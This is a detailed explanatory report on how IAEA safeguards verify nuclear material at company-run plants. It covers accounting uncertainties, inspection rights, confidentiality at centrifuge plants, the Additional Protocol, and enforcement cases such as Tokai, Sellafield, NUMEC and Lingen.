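To keep false alarms at 5%, the alarm threshold has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero. In the example that is 1.645 × 48, or 79 kg of U-235. If somebody took exactly 79 kg, however, the measured gap would fall below the threshold half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For a 95% chance of crossing the threshold, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations higher. The two margins add up to 3.29 standard deviations:

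3.29 × 48 kg = 158 kg of U-235

That is slightly more than two significant quantities of 75 kg each. Removing one significant quantity would raise the alarm about 47% of the time.

The result depends on how many false alarms the IAEA will accept. The 2001 edition of the IAEA's glossary put the usual false-alarm rate at 5% or less, while the 2022 edition gives 1% as its example. At 1%, the plant would have to lose about 191 kg of U-235 for a 95% chance of detection, and the chance of detecting a 75 kg loss would fall to about 22%.

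False alarms interrupt production, and Kuperman and colleagues warn that operators who get too many may ignore the alarms or switch off the system. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued in 2005 that after the September 11 attacks the public would accept more false alarms in return for better detection. A lower alarm threshold would catch more thefts, but it would also send investigators to more plants where nothing had been stolen. More accurate measurement would improve detection without causing more false alarms.

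The significant quantity is a rough benchmark. It is larger than the minimum mass that can sustain a chain reaction because it allows for losses in manufacturing. The current values are 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of U-235 in highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of U-235 in uranium enriched below 20%. The time available to respond if material goes missing also depends on the type of material. The glossary estimates that a state with everything else ready would need one to three weeks to turn plutonium oxide into metal bomb components, but three to twelve months if it started with low-enriched uranium, which it would first have to enrich further.

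All these calculations assume the operator keeps honest records. Suppose an operator removes uranium from several drums but continues to list them as full. The closing inventory will be too high by the amount removed, so the MUF will not change. Only someone who measures the drums independently can find the shortage.

An operator can also adjust the MUF by exaggerating how much uranium went into waste. That entry is hard to challenge because the expected uncertainty is 25% for a waste store, compared with 4% for a separate scrap store. The IAEA therefore looks at trends over several years as well as single balances. Random errors should produce gains in some years and losses in others. A shortage that keeps growing suggests a faulty instrument, material trapped in the plant or gradual theft.

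### The same sum at a plutonium plant

A reprocessing plant dissolves spent reactor fuel and separates the plutonium. Rokkasho, in northern Japan, is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing roughly 8 tonnes of plutonium. The glossary gives 1% as the expected uncertainty (one standard deviation) for closing a plutonium balance at such a plant, which is about 80 kg for a year's plutonium at Rokkasho.

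3.29 × 80 kg = 263 kg of plutonium

That is almost 33 significant quantities. If someone took 8 kg over the year, the annual balance would trigger an alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was missing, so it is nearly useless for detecting a theft of that size.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a similar calculation in 1990 and got 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, which implies a throughput of about 7.5 tonnes. Miller used a formula from the IAEA, which had once set its accounting goals according to what each plant's measurements could detect. Lyman found that the agency had apparently abandoned that practice by 1991. Some people saw the change as an attempt to raise standards, but Lyman suspected it also hid how poorly conventional accounting performed.

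The 1% figure dates from operating experience in the 1970s, and a modern plant may do better. But to detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and 5% false alarms, the standard deviation could be no more than about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of a year's throughput, which would require measurements more than 30 times as accurate. An older study in the archive of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, similarly found that a plant handling 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could meet the detection goals for slow diversion with suitable design features, but that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg would need more than that.

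### Two discrepancies at Tokai

At two plants in Tokai, Japan, ordinary industrial problems produced gaps of many significant quantities. Both plants belonged to the Power Reactor and Nuclear Fuel Development Corporation (PNC), which the government funded, but a private company would face the same chemistry.

One of the plants made reactor fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it started up in 1988, its operators noticed that an unusual amount of powder was staying in the equipment. With specialists from Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, they designed a system to measure this "holdup" from outside the glove boxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. The measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

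By 1994 the plant's MUF had grown to about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of it was dust, 15% of 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the measurements could not rule out the removal of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted PNC to cut open the glove boxes, take the material out and analyse it chemically. PNC resisted until 1994, when the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, revealed the discrepancy. Officials then confirmed that the plutonium had accumulated as dust in 17 glove boxes. WISE (1994), an anti-nuclear news service, quoted a PNC spokesman as saying, "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck."

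PNC shut the plant, recovered the material and replaced equipment at a cost of about $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF was below 10 kg. The explanation was innocent, but establishing that took more than two years after the disclosure, far longer than a state would need to make the plutonium into bomb components.

The other Tokai plant reprocessed spent fuel. *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (The Japan Times, 2003) reports that the Japanese government announced in January 2003 that the plutonium extracted there since operations began was 206 kg short. The shortfall was more than 25 significant quantities, and nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was thought to have handled. The government denied that anyone had removed any plutonium.

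This gap was the total of 25 years of differences between the shippers' figures and the receiver's, not MUF, as the science ministry, MEXT, explained in *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), a paper on the plant's accounting. A power station can't weigh the plutonium inside its spent fuel, so it counts the assemblies and uses a computer code to estimate how much plutonium they contain. The reprocessing plant makes the first measurement, after chopping up and dissolving the fuel. Any error in the code shows up as a difference between the two sites' figures, as does any plutonium that decays or sticks to discarded metal before that measurement.

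By April the government had accounted for most of the shortfall, as The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported:

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| In highly radioactive liquid waste | 106 kg |
| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck to discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |

The ministry attributed the discrepancy to a computational error and said the IAEA had endorsed its findings. The IAEA had already announced that past measurements of the waste were wrong and that it was still confident nobody had diverted any material, according to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*. The agency had been working on the problem for years, and had agreed with Japan in 1996 to take random samples of waste already in the storage tanks.

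Lyman questioned how the government could produce such precise figures when plutonium in waste and old fuel tubes is so hard to measure. The objection is fair, because the explanation is only as reliable as the measurements behind it. The remaining 59 kg is still more than seven significant quantities, but it is less than 1% of the plant's total, so errors in estimating the plutonium in spent fuel could plausibly account for it. The figures show no sign of theft, but they are not accurate enough to rule it out.

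### What seals and cameras add

Because a balance can be so imprecise, the model agreement supplements accounting with containment and surveillance. Containment means walls, tanks, containers and other barriers that material cannot leave unnoticed. Surveillance means watching, usually with cameras. These measures can show that nobody has opened a can of plutonium since someone last measured its contents, but not how much plutonium is in it.

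A seal is meant to make tampering visible, so it does not have to be strong. Some seals are metal loops with unique markings that inspectors check on site or take back to Vienna. Others send light through a fibre-optic cable and record the time whenever someone opens the loop. Inspectors also have to examine the container, because someone could cut a hole in the back and leave the seal intact.

Seals and cameras work best on material that stays in place. A reactor core may stay closed for 18 months. If it has been under seal since the last inspection, inspectors can accept its contents from the records and check the fuel when the core is next opened. The same approach suits sealed stores. Where material would be difficult to measure again, the IAEA normally uses two independent methods, such as a seal and a camera, so that it doesn't have to repeat the whole inventory if one fails.

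An employee may damage a seal by accident or remove it in an emergency, so a broken seal does not prove theft. Inspectors can tell whether any material was taken only by measuring it again, so a plant that relies on seals still needs a way to measure its material.

At reprocessing plants, operators and inspectors have put seals on tanks of plutonium solution and installed cameras over the spent fuel pools. Kuperman and colleagues point out that many other parts of these plants have too many pipes, pumps and valves for seals or cameras to cover. The accounts are also weakest in those parts.

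### What more frequent balances add

More frequent balances make a sudden theft easier to detect, because less material passes through the plant between counts. If Rokkasho could close its balance every week, about 154 kg of plutonium would pass through between counts. With an uncertainty of 1%, the detectable loss would be 3.29 × 1.54 kg, or about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller also found that weekly inventories could detect the abrupt removal of 8 kg.

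A plant that needs a week to take an inventory cannot take one every week and still operate. The practical alternative is near-real-time accountancy, in which the operator keeps detailed, up-to-date figures for every item and estimates what is inside each piece of equipment while the plant is running. The IAEA receives these figures with their uncertainties and can close balances much more often. But the estimates of material inside the equipment have their own errors, which do not shrink when the accounting period gets shorter, so the 5 kg figure is optimistic.

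Slow theft remains difficult to detect. Someone who took 154 grams a week would have a significant quantity after a year, yet each weekly loss would be only a tenth of that week's standard deviation. Adding up the weekly results helps if the errors are random, because they partly cancel. In the most favourable case, with independent errors, the standard deviation for the year would fall from 80 kg to about 11 kg. The detectable loss would then be about 36 kg, still more than four significant quantities. If the error comes from an instrument that always reads 1% low, frequent balances do not reduce it, and the operator has to find the fault by testing the instrument against a known standard.

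The operator also has to act on the figures. In 2001 British Nuclear Fuels (BNFL), which ran the Thorp reprocessing plant at Sellafield, and Euratom officials described the plant's near-real-time accountancy as fully operational. Later, a pipe feeding one of the tanks where the plant measured incoming material began to leak. About 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium escaped, and nobody noticed for eight months.

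The leak did eventually show up in the accounts. In March 2005 the plant's safeguards department noticed an abnormal difference between the quantities shipped and received, while several safety instruments were malfunctioning. Staff took another month to confirm the leak. BNFL's own review then concluded that the accounting system produced overall balances and had not been designed to track material closer to real time. Lyman called the earlier claim a bluff.

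## What inspectors may see on company premises

A company's accounts are useful to the IAEA only if inspectors can compare them with the plant. Inspectors' rights of access begin before the plant is built, and how much access they have depends on the purpose of the visit.

### Before the plant opens

A government must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear plant as soon as it decides to build or authorise one. The first notice can be as brief as "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each", an example from the IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016). The government then submits a completed design questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts, and a version describing the plant as built at least 180 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The questionnaire covers the plant's capacity and layout,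 the route material will take through it, and how staff will measure that material.

The duty to report this early dates from a 1992 decision by the IAEA Board. INFCIRC/153 requires only that governments provide design information "as early as possible" before nuclear material enters a new plant, so a government could wait until a plant was nearly finished before describing it.

Inspectors then check that the building matches the description. They can visit before construction begins, take photographs during construction, and later walk through with detailed plans, looking for features missing from the drawings. This design verification takes them further into a plant than a routine inspection does. They may need to see control rooms, storerooms without any nuclear material, and areas that are too radioactive to enter while the plant is running. They often do this work during the annual inventory,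 when many plants stop operating. The IAEA keeps the right to verify the design until the plant has been decommissioned. If the company wants to change the layout, its government must inform the IAEA well in advance, because the agency may have to move cameras or install new equipment.

### Inspections and their limits

Once there is material to check, INFCIRC/153 provides for ad hoc, routine and special inspections. The table compares them with design verification.

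| Visit | Purpose | Where inspectors may go | Minimum notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design verification | Compare the plant with its declared design | All parts of the plant that matter for safeguards | One week |
| Ad hoc inspection | Check the state's first inventory report and later changes, until detailed rules for the plant are in place | Anywhere that the report or earlier inspections indicate nuclear material | One week |
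| Ad hoc inspection of a shipment | Identify and measure material before export or after import | The place where the company packs or unpacks it | 24 hours |
| Routine inspection | Compare reports with records, verify the material and look into unexplained differences | Agreed strategic points, and the records | 24 hours for plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, otherwise one week; none for some visits |
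| Special inspection | Follow up a report of a possible loss, or fill gaps in the state's information | Further places or records, in agreement with the state | As soon as possible after consultation |

Strategic points are the places that together provide all the information the IAEA needs under normal conditions. At a fuel plant, they might include the uranium store and the weighing stations. An inspector on a routine visit has no general right to inspect the workshop next door.

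For plants that handle only uranium enriched to 5% or less, the yearly ceiling on routine inspections is 100 person-days plus 0.4 for every effective kilogram. For low-enriched uranium, effective kilograms are the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The fuel plant in the earlier example shipped 395,000 kg of uranium enriched to 4%:

395,000 × 0.04² = 632 effective kilograms

100 + 0.4 × 632 = about 353 person-days a year

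A short visit by one inspector uses up a whole person-day, according to the IAEA's 2022 glossary.

The IAEA may carry out some routine inspections without notice, choosing them at random. A company that knows a week ahead when inspectors are coming has time to borrow material from another site to hide a shortage. States have to give inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least a year, because otherwise inspectors would have to apply for a visa before each visit, which would reveal that they were coming.

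Some operators also send figures to a secure electronic mailbox, in some cases daily. This commits the company to the figures before it knows whether anyone will come to check them, so the IAEA can get the same assurance from fewer days of inspection.

Special inspections formally give the IAEA the widest access, since they can cover places outside the agreed strategic points. But the IAEA must first consult the government and get its agreement to the extra access. The agency acknowledges that it has not often carried out special inspections.

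### Who lets the inspectors in

The state authority notifies the company, and the company lets the inspectors in. State officials may escort the inspectors but must not delay them. When a visit is unannounced, the nearest official may be hours away, and the IAEA's position is that inspectors may go ahead without one. Inspectors may not operate equipment or give orders to staff, so if they want a cylinder moved, they ask the operator to do it.

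The state pays for the inspectors' safety on site, including radiation monitoring and any training they need for that plant. If the state rejects an inspector, the IAEA proposes another, but its Board can take up repeated refusals. The IAEA sends the results to the government, normally within 60 days, and the government decides whether to pass them on to the company.

If a company refuses entry, the IAEA cannot force its way in, so the government has to use its licensing and other powers to get inspectors in. If the government fails, the state has broken its agreement with the IAEA. US law has its own rules on consent and warrants.

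A government that thinks the company's objection has merit can dispute the IAEA's request, but if the Board decides that access is essential and urgent, it can call on the state to provide it before the dispute is settled. When an accident or natural disaster makes entry impossible, the state and the IAEA must agree on another way to check the material, and the IAEA's Director General reports the arrangement to the Board.

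### What the IAEA must keep secret

INFCIRC/153 protects business secrets mainly through three paragraphs. Paragraph 5 sets the general rule that the IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, organisation or person. The agency may share specific details with its Board and with staff who need them for their work, but only as far as its duties require. It may publish summary figures if the Board decides to and the states concerned agree.

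Paragraph 8 limits the IAEA to the minimum information it needs and lets a state keep particularly sensitive design documents instead of sending them to the agency. Inspectors read these documents on the state's premises. The documents stay there, normally at the plant under an IAEA seal, so that inspectors can consult the same ones again and would notice any tampering. Under paragraph 9, the IAEA must arrange its visits to protect any secrets that inspectors come across.

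These confidentiality rules control documents better than they control what people remember. An inspector who has seen a machine may later work for someone else. The Board's members are governments, and some of them own or promote competing companies. The Additional Protocol later required a stricter regime, with confidentiality terms in staff contracts, procedures for suspected breaches and regular review by the Board. Even so, a company with a valuable design will want to limit what inspectors see.

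### The cascade hall

Gas centrifuge plants make this conflict especially hard to resolve. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the lighter U-235 separates slightly from the rest. One machine enriches the gas very little, so a plant pipes many together in groups called cascades. The design is worth a lot of money, and it is also dangerous to reveal, because the machines that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs.

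Material accounts cannot rule out the enrichment of undeclared uranium. If the operator brings in a cylinder of it, enriches it and takes it away again, none of that uranium enters the books, so they still balance. Inspectors have to go into the cascade hall to find out whether someone has added a valve or rearranged the pipes.

The operators of the Almelo uranium enrichment plant in the Netherlands refused to let IAEA inspectors inside, according to a former IAEA official quoted in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews from PNNL, an American government laboratory. The inspectors could check what went in and out of the plant, but from outside they could not rule out that it was enriching uranium further than declared.

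Disputes of this kind delayed a standard approach for more than ten years, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), a study based on American, British and German government documents. The project brought together the United Kingdom, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan, Australia, the IAEA and Euratom. The first three shared their centrifuge technology under a treaty, but had great difficulty agreeing among themselves. By late 1981 the British and West Germans feared that the Dutch would settle terms for Almelo on their own. Walker thinks the partnership was still worth the trouble, because shared control of the technology was itself valuable for non-proliferation.

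The compromise was "limited frequency unannounced access". Inspectors do most of their work outside the cascade halls, weighing and sampling cylinders of uranium. On a limited number of occasions, they enter the halls without warning to take measurements and look for new valves, withdrawal points or changes in the piping.

The operator must make every cylinder that enters or leaves available for checking, and the IAEA aims to verify at least 20% of the flow at random. If a company falsified five cylinders, a 20% check would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of selecting at least one. With ten, the chance would be 89%.

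The IAEA's design guide for enrichment plants suggests sorting activities in the hall into those inspectors carry out, those they may watch and those the operator should conceal. A fixed walking route can then take inspectors past the pipes without exposing the proprietary parts of the machines. The guide treats curtains and covers as a fallback for when keeping inspectors away from a spot is not enough to protect the secret.

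Since 1996 inspectors have also taken environmental samples, for instance by wiping surfaces with a cloth. Tiny traces of uranium escape, and a laboratory can tell whether any are more enriched than the company declared. This suits both sides fairly well, since the traces contain evidence about the uranium but very little about how the centrifuges work.

### Brazil's screens at Resende

In 2004 Brazil was preparing to start a centrifuge plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. A state company owned the plant and the navy had designed the centrifuges, but Brazil gave a commercial reason for hiding them. It said they had two magnetic bearings where others had one, and that competitors would copy them. It also worried that two hours would not be enough time to cover the equipment before inspectors came in, according to Squassoni and Fite in *Brazil as Litmus Test*.

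Inspectors who arrived in April could not see much of the plant. In October they reportedly saw pipes and valves but no other centrifuge components (*Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement*, Arms Control Today, 2005). Brazil and the IAEA reached a deal late that year. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazil could apparently cover the bearings in the first four cascades, but had to redesign the casings of later machines. The plan also called for extra seals, cameras or similar measures where uranium gas enters and leaves the cascades.

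Critics found the secrecy suspicious. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities. The Wisconsin Project's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* argued that Brazil was probably hiding where its design had come from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a former employee of a German firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco, the European enrichment company. Germany wanted to prosecute Schaab for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the Wisconsin Project cited evidence that he had helped Brazil too. Brazil's science minister insisted the technology was entirely Brazilian. Squassoni and Fite treated the foreign origin as a persistent rumour and saw no reason to doubt that Brazil meant to remain without nuclear weapons.

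Even if the critics were right about the blueprints, stealing a design is different from diverting uranium. To detect diversion, inspectors mostly need to see the pipes and the points where gas enters and leaves, which they can still do when the bearings are covered.

Hiding the centrifuges does weaken another check. At some plants the IAEA compares the enrichment work that the declared uranium required with the plant's design capacity. If an operator understated what its centrifuges could do, it could use the spare capacity to enrich undeclared uranium, and this comparison would miss it. Squassoni and Fite noted that secrecy had left the real efficiency of Brazil's centrifuges unknown. The extra measures at Resende partly make up for this, because undeclared uranium would still have to enter and leave the centrifuges.

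The complaint that secrecy weakens inspection is partly right. By 2005 the IAEA had about 20 years' experience at centrifuge plants, mostly in Germany, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Japan. No diversion from those plants is publicly known. That record is only modest evidence that limited access works, because none of the four governments is known to have tried to cheat.

The IAEA worries more about how quickly a plant could make highly enriched uranium. Its design guide warns that some plants could do this from low-enriched uranium sooner than experts once assumed, so an occasional visit might come too late. The remedies include instruments on the pipes that measure flow and enrichment, and additional random inspections. These need not reveal more of the centrifuge, but they do require more cooperation from the company.

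The clearest harm from secrecy was delay, which lasted more than a decade in Europe and most of 2004 at Resende. Relations with at least one company, Urenco, have improved a good deal since the refusal at its Almelo plant. In August 2024 Urenco announced a centre at its Capenhurst site in England for testing safeguards methods and training people to use them (Urenco's *Centre of excellence for non-proliferation and safeguards announced* (2024)).

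### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nearly all these access rights depend on something a government has declared. A secret plant has no design questionnaire and no strategic points. If it runs on undeclared uranium, it also has no effect on any other plant's accounts, so inspectors can't detect it by checking them.

Iraq ran a clandestine weapons programme despite having a comprehensive safeguards agreement. The programme was discovered in 1991, after the Gulf War. The agreement covered all nuclear material in the country, declared or not, but inspections concentrated on what Iraq had chosen to report. The IAEA could in principle have asked for a special inspection elsewhere, but it needed grounds for suspecting a particular place, and the ordinary reports provided little evidence for that.

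According to an IAEA account of the reforms that followed, the agency also began to look for undeclared material and activities because of what happened in Iraq and later in North Korea. It could take some of the new measures under existing agreements, but others needed new legal authority, so the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in May 1997.

### What the Additional Protocol adds

The protocol first widens what a government has to declare. This includes fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of certain equipment, uranium mines, exports of specified equipment, and plans for developing the fuel cycle. Many of the companies involved would not consider themselves part of the nuclear industry. One example in the IAEA's guidance is a firm that holds several hundred tonnes of uranium oxide for making ceramics. The government has to report this material, but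 it can estimate the quantity. The first declarations are due within 180 days and most updates by 15 May each year.

With this information, the IAEA can look for things that do not fit together, such as a factory making centrifuge parts in a country with no enrichment plant. It can then ask for "complementary access". The rules depend on the location:

- **On a nuclear site**, inspectors may go to any building. They normally give 24 hours' notice, but if they are already there for an inspection or design verification, two hours is enough, and in exceptional cases less.
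- **At other declared places**, such as an equipment factory, they may visit to settle a question about the declaration, with 24 hours' notice. If the state cannot provide access, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA in another way.
- **Anywhere else in the country**, they may take environmental samples, also with 24 hours' notice. They can look around and use other methods only if the samples leave the question open.

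Two hours gives a company time to put away its drawings, but hardly enough to dismantle process equipment and remove every trace of uranium.

The protocol also protects companies from constant visits. The IAEA may not check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", must give its reasons in writing, and can come only during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise. If something looks inconsistent, the agency normally has to let the government explain before it asks to visit. Complementary access is fairly rare. During a period when pandemic restrictions were easing, the IAEA carried out 2,262 inspections, 676 design verifications and 140 complementary accesses, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

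A government can ask for managed access, which means arranging a visit so that inspectors do not see certain things. It may do this to protect trade secrets, to prevent the spread of knowledge useful for weapons, or to maintain safety and security. It can tell the IAEA in advance where it expects to need managed access. For example, the company might lead inspectors along a route that avoids a sensitive machine but still lets them understand what the building is for. Photographs would need care, because the IAEA counts taking them as part of "visual observation".

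Whatever the company hides, the IAEA must still be able to obtain "credible assurance" that the place contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The protocol does not define how much assurance is credible, so the government and the agency have to work that out, sometimes while inspectors wait to enter. Managed access can fail if inspectors need to see the same thing the company needs to hide. A compromise was possible at Resende because the secret bearings were separate from the pipes that inspectors needed to see, but it may be harder to find one for AI weights in a data centre.

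### The planned US-Saudi agreement

Brazil had not accepted the Additional Protocol when it negotiated over Resende. One of its diplomats argued in 2004 that an open democracy with a strong record of compliance did not need the protocol's extra measures. The nuclear cooperation agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia planned in 2026 also does not include the protocol.

A reactor built under that agreement would still come under Saudi Arabia's comprehensive safeguards agreement. The IAEA would receive its design, check its fuel and make routine inspections, some of them unannounced. It would have much weaker rights elsewhere. Saudi Arabia would not have to declare a workshop that made centrifuge parts or a laboratory that studied enrichment without using uranium. If the IAEA became suspicious of a building away from the reactor, it could not insist on taking samples there at 24 hours'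 notice and would have to ask for a voluntary visit or try to arrange a special inspection. The government could prolong the discussions over either.

The United States could negotiate additional rights for itself, such as rights over equipment that American companies supply. The IAEA would not automatically gain those rights, and they would not automatically cover technology that Saudi Arabia bought from another country or developed itself.

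## What happens when a company's accounts or a state's declarations are wrong

Most errors in nuclear accounts have ordinary causes, such as a mistyped weight or a drum on the wrong shelf. The response to an error begins at the plant and can, in principle, reach the UN Security Council. A company at fault answers to its national regulator and courts and, in the EU, to the European Commission, but only the government answers to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

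### From a question to the Security Council

An inspector who finds that a record does not match a container first asks the company's staff to explain. If the staff find a mistake, the company corrects its books and the state authority sends the IAEA a corrected report. If a report still does not make sense, the IAEA can ask the government to clarify it.

The government must send the IAEA a special report when material may be missing, or when a barrier or seal has changed unexpectedly in a way that could have let someone remove material. The report can lead to a special inspection.

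Meanwhile, the national authority deals with the company. The IAEA's guide for state authorities describes the enforcement measures available. A written notice may have no legal force, but a company must answer a formal request made under a regulation. The authority can impose an administrative fine without going to court, and needs less proof than a criminal case requires. Prosecution is generally for violations with serious consequences, such as theft. The guide also describes an appeals process, in which a higher official reconsiders the decision.

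If the IAEA is still not satisfied, its Director General takes the matter to the Board. Paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153 lets the Board demand urgent action. Under paragraph 19, if the Board finds that the agency cannot rule out diversion, it may report the state to the Security Council, after weighing how much assurance the inspections have provided and giving the government every reasonable chance to supply more. The Board does not have to prove a theft or identify who committed it, and the state cannot take the finding to arbitration.

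Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board finds that a state has failed to comply, it "shall" call for an immediate remedy and "shall" report the matter to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does not correct the failure within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for supplied materials back, and the IAEA can suspend the state's membership rights.

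The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but it does not have to act, and any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution. The Board can press the government to fine a company or revoke its licence, but cannot do either itself.

### Two fuel rods at Millstone

Most violations never reach the Board. When two fuel rods went missing from the privately owned Millstone power plant, the case went only to the American regulator. The operator investigated and concluded that someone had very likely sent the rods to a licensed site for low-level radioactive waste. The regulator reviewed the evidence, agreed, and fined the company for failing to control and account for the rods.

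The regulator then looked for the same fault at other sites. According to the IAEA's case study, the regulator took enforcement action at 12 of the first 13 sites it inspected, so it extended the inspections to every power reactor and every other site that kept spent fuel under water. A typical visit took two inspectors four days. At that rate, the 73 inspections would have needed 584 person-days, and the regulator had to hire recent retirees and borrow staff from its regional offices. At one more site, a small container of irradiated fuel pellets was missing, and that operator also concluded that it had most likely gone to a waste site.

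Every site with a violation had failed to include all its nuclear material in its inventory. At over 90% of reactor sites, fuel had been damaged or individual rods replaced at some point, so the gap in the industry's standard affected almost all of them. The regulator and the companies rewrote the standard. Fining one plant would not have corrected a mistake that most of the industry was making.

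### The uranium missing from NUMEC

A more serious case began at the Nuclear Materials and Equipment Corporation (NUMEC), a private company that processed uranium in Apollo, Pennsylvania. In 1965 the company could not account for a large quantity of enriched uranium, most of which belonged to the US government. The plant was not under IAEA safeguards, so the company had to explain the missing uranium only to American officials. The General Accounting Office (1967), which audits the government for Congress, later reviewed what had gone wrong.

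In 1955 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then licensed nuclear companies, decided not to impose detailed accounting requirements on them. It reasoned that "prudent businessmen" would take care of valuable material they would have to pay for if they lost it, and that the threat of prison would deter theft. AEC officials surveyed NUMEC's accounts and repeatedly found them inadequate, but they mostly just made suggestions.

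The largest gap was in a contract for a nuclear rocket engine. In 1964 the AEC's working papers showed 274.2 kg of uranium in the books and 185.8 kg in the physical inventory, a difference of 88.4 kg. Officials postponed a full survey, partly to let NUMEC's new accounting representative settle in, and then cancelled it. When NUMEC was closing the contract in spring 1965, the officials took an inventory themselves and found a loss of 53 kg of U-235, for which NUMEC would owe about $735,000.

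NUMEC rejected the figure. It said about 700 used filters in storage contained a substantial amount of uranium that nobody had measured. It also dug up two pits where it had buried waste and recovered about 7.4 kg of U-235.

In November 1965 the AEC added up all the plant's losses since it had opened in 1957:

178 kg lost − 84.2 kg explained = 93.8 kg of U-235 unaccounted for

If all of that was in highly enriched uranium, it was nearly four significant quantities. NUMEC itself had reported total losses of only 149 kg. The AEC noted that the plant had lost more than comparable ones, but did not think the loss was unexpectedly large for such difficult work. Its team found no evidence of diversion but could not rule it out. The General Accounting Office could not say what had happened to the uranium either, because the company's records did not link losses to particular jobs, parts of the plant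 or periods.

Some people suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel's weapons programme, with or without the US government's acquiescence. A secret review for Congress in 1978 did not settle the question, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Report on the 1965 NUMEC Affair Declassified* (2010). Thomas (2017) reported in *Nuclear material doled out ‘like it was candy’ 50 years ago* that many investigations had found no hard evidence against the company, and suggested that the only way to find out what happened might be to dig up its old waste dump.

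The AEC stopped relying on prudent businessmen in May 1966. In January 1967 it approved rules that required certain companies to submit written accounting procedures and take an inventory at least once a year. Under the old policy, having to pay for lost uranium gave companies a good reason not to waste it, but even with better bookkeeping, a dishonest owner with a willing buyer could have treated the payment as a business expense.

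### Three boxes from Lingen

The European Commission can punish a company directly, and in 1990 it punished Advanced Nuclear Fuels (ANF) over an accident. ANF ran a private fuel plant at Lingen, West Germany, and regularly received uranium from its parent company in Richland, Washington. The *Commission Decision of 1 August 1990* (1990) describes what happened.

On 8 May staff took one box of uranium pellets from a pallet, left the pallet outside near the empty containers and forgot about it. The pallet still held three boxes, weighing 147 kg in total, of uranium enriched to 2.7% and 3.95%. Three days later another employee was loading 72 empty containers for Richland and added the pallet to the shipment. He saw the radioactivity labels, assumed they were out of date and replaced them with labels marked "empty". An ordinary haulage firm drove the uranium to Luxembourg airport, and a cargo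 plane took it to Seattle. Staff at Richland discovered it on 15 May during a routine radiation check, and ANF Lingen told the Commission the next day.

If all three boxes contained uranium oxide, they held about 4.5 kg of U-235, or 6% of a significant quantity. The seals showed that nobody had opened the boxes. The Commission accepted that the export was unintentional and was not diversion. But the company had still exported nuclear material without notice, and its accounts were wrong. The Commission blamed a series of negligent acts and the lack of any second check.

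The Commission placed ANF under outside administration for four months, the longest period the Euratom Treaty allows. The only more severe sanction is removing a company's nuclear material. The Commission and the West German government jointly appointed the administrators, who could see any document and give instructions to managers and staff, but only on matters related to safeguards. ANF kept control of the rest of its business.

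The company appealed in October, which automatically suspended the sanction. But it did not object to the administrators staying, and the court ordered immediate enforcement on 7 December, two weeks before their term ended. The European Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) notes that ANF had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and returned the empty containers without a similar mistake. It also notes that the company did not know any uranium was missing until someone else told it.

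In its final ruling, on 21 January 1993, the court rejected all three of ANF's arguments, according to a case report by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The company first argued that an unintentional export was not a serious violation. The court replied that the rules were fundamental to preventing diversion, so any breach was serious. ANF also objected that the Commission had acted after the violation was over, but the treaty does not limit sanctions to continuing violations.

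ANF's third argument was that the sanction was disproportionate, because it had already changed its procedures and the administrators had ended up making only some recommendations. The court said that administrators, unlike visiting inspectors, could impose changes against the management's will, and that nobody had shown that ANF's own improvements would have satisfied the Commission. That explains why the power might be useful, but it does not quite answer ANF's complaint that it had been cooperating.

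### The leak at Sellafield

The Commission was more lenient with Sellafield, where far more material was involved. British Nuclear Group, a state-owned company, operated the THORP reprocessing plant there, and a government agency, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, owned the plant. Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the leak discovered in April 2005 contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, though Lyman puts the plutonium at 190 kg. All the leaked material stayed inside a sealed cell, and the operator later recovered it.

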